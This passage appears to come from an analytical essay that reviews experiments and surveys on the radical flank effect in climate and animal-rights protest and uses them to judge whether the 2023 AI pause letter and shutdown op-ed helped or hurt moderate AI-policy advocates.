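Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.24 points in the first experiment and 3.8 points in the second. Both increases were about 0.14 standard deviations, which is small. A randomly chosen participant who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive than a randomly chosen participant who had read about peaceful ones about 54 per cent of the time. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats.

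The explanation seems to be contrast, since participants who read about people throwing stones thought the moderates less radical and identified with them more. But there was also a hint in the climate experiment that association with radicals hurt the moderates. When Simpson and colleagues accounted for how popular participants thought the moderates were with other people, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative.

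A radical demand had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. It made participants identify somewhat more with the moderates in the first experiment, but not in the second.

However, the animal rights group itself lost a lot of support when it demanded an end to all consumption of animals. Its support fell from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the fall that radical tactics caused.

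### Just Stop Oil on the M25

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the effect in real life. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, which ran the study, knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protest. Of these, 1,415 answered again in the two weeks after it started. The moderate group in the study was Friends of the Earth.

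Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. For each extra point of awareness, identification with the group rose by 0.14 points and support for it by 0.09.

The average effect on the public must have been tiny. Awareness rose by only 0.21 points, because most people had already heard of Just Stop Oil. If the estimates are in the survey's own units, the protest accounts for about 0.02 points of support, a third of the total rise of 0.06. The COP27 climate summit, held in the same fortnight, may explain much of the rest.

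Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies. The estimate was slightly negative but not statistically significant, and there were weak signs that people who already disliked climate groups became more opposed. The protest may therefore have made a moderate organisation more popular without increasing support for the policies that organisation wanted. Social Change Lab also warned that its survey presented the two groups side by side, which makes the difference between them look starker, and that the effect may occur only in a large movement with clearly separate wings.

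Just Stop Oil was almost the reverse of the 2023 calls, in that it used very disruptive tactics to pursue a fairly limited demand, an end to new licences for North Sea oil and gas. When it gave up disruptive protest in March 2025, it said it had won.

### Results that point the other way

The largest experiment found no benefit for moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* (the French study) tested 8,001 people in France, nearly three times as many as Simpson's two experiments together. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax.

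*They’re going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, suggests one reason why results differ. A radical wing raised support for a moderate group when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals, but not when they endorsed what the radicals had done. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments whose results differed. A radical wing helped the moderates in the British experiment, which had 485 people. In the American one, which had 455, it only hurt the radicals, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly.

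Researchers also disagree about whether the cause itself suffers. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme protest reduced support for the cause in five of six experiments. Joly found that people in Germany disliked climate activists' blockades, but that the blockades had no significant effect on support for the activists' goals. A psychologist who ran studies in Australia and Britain similarly told Anthropocene Magazine that the public turned against the disruptive activists but not the wider movement (*The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, 2025).

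These studies fairly consistently find that people dislike activists who use extreme tactics, but the effect on everyone else is small and could be positive or negative.

### Where the 2023 calls fit

A letter and a magazine article are ordinary ways to influence a government, so the closest condition in Simpson's experiments is a radical demand with peaceful tactics. Yudkowsky's demand for a shutdown resembles the demand to end fossil fuels within a year. The six-month pause is harder to classify and may be closer to the moderate demands.

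In that condition, support for the moderates was 0.22 points higher on the 7-point scale, and 1.8 points higher on the 100-point scale, than when both groups were moderate. Simpson and colleagues did not report a separate test of this comparison. If the two conditions had equal numbers of participants, the 95 per cent ranges for these differences are roughly −0.1 to +0.5 and −2 to +5.5. The radical demand may therefore have had no effect on support for the moderates or raised it slightly, but it is unlikely to have lowered it much.

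That is mildly good news for the letter's defenders, but the experiments' design made a contrast effect more likely, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. An official, however, might have heard about the airstrikes in March and met a moderate in October.

The airstrike sentence also makes the op-ed harder to classify. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, and the radical activists in Simpson's first experiment sometimes advocated violence. Yudkowsky wanted states, not activists, to use force. But some readers took the sentence as a call for violence, as Andreessen seems to have done, and for them the op-ed was radical in both senses. The moderates did no worse in that condition either. However, the participants had also read about entrails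 and blocked roads, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of violent words.

### Would officials react like the public?

No experiment seems to have tested the effect of a radical wing in AI advocacy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) comes closest, but it is about which of AI's dangers campaigners should mention to win public support. Hoes and Gilardi also varied the danger that people read about, not the group warning of it.

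The existing studies measure public feeling or, in Haines's case, donations. Legislators also have to consider votes, party leaders and what an opponent could put in an advertisement. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts a group's actions more than its stated aims. Legislators routinely work with proposals, so an extreme demand may matter more to them than to the public. In survey experiments on ordinary American policy questions, adding an extreme option made the milder option on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it. The same effect could have helped Matheny's reporting rules even if it didn't improve Matheny's own standing.

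An effect this small would be very hard to detect among officials. An experiment needs about 800 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, and Congress has 535 members. Even the survey of local officials by Hatz and colleagues was too small to detect it reliably.

Whether officials could tell the wings apart matters more. People inside the field can tell them apart. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* puts PauseAI and MIRI among the radicals and contrasts them with people who look for cheap safety measures that AI companies might accept. Outsiders, though, kept seeing the same names on both sides. Bengio, for example, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Even a sympathetic commenter replying to tlevin in *tlevin's shortform* listed the letter, the extinction statement, Hinton's departure from Google and the op-ed together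 as moves that had helped shift the Overton window, and an opponent could group them just as easily.

### Predictions for the 2023 record

The moderates' main fear, as Leahy and Gabe describe it, was that anyone who endorsed an infeasible policy would be listened to less on feasible ones. The experiments support this fear for the person who makes the demand, but they give much less reason to think that the demand would do the same damage to others. These findings lead to three predictions.

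| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The calls cost their authors more than they cost the moderates | Officials avoided Yudkowsky or the institute but kept listening to advisers who had not backed a halt | Officials turned moderates away because of the two texts |
| Moderates who openly rejected a pause gained the most | Officials adopted milder measures from such people and presented them as the sensible alternative | Moderates who stayed silent or endorsed the pause did just as well |
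| Moderates suffered mainly where opponents merged the two wings, and more as time passed | Later attacks treated audits, licences and a shutdown as one programme | Officials made the connection themselves in the spring of 2023 |

The second prediction is the least certain, because it relies heavily on the Austrian experiment, which compared moderates who criticised the radicals with moderates who endorsed them. In Simpson's experiments, the moderates said nothing about the radicals and still benefited.

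All three predicted effects are small. If officials' views changed a great deal in 2023, these studies give little reason to attribute most of that change to a radical wing.
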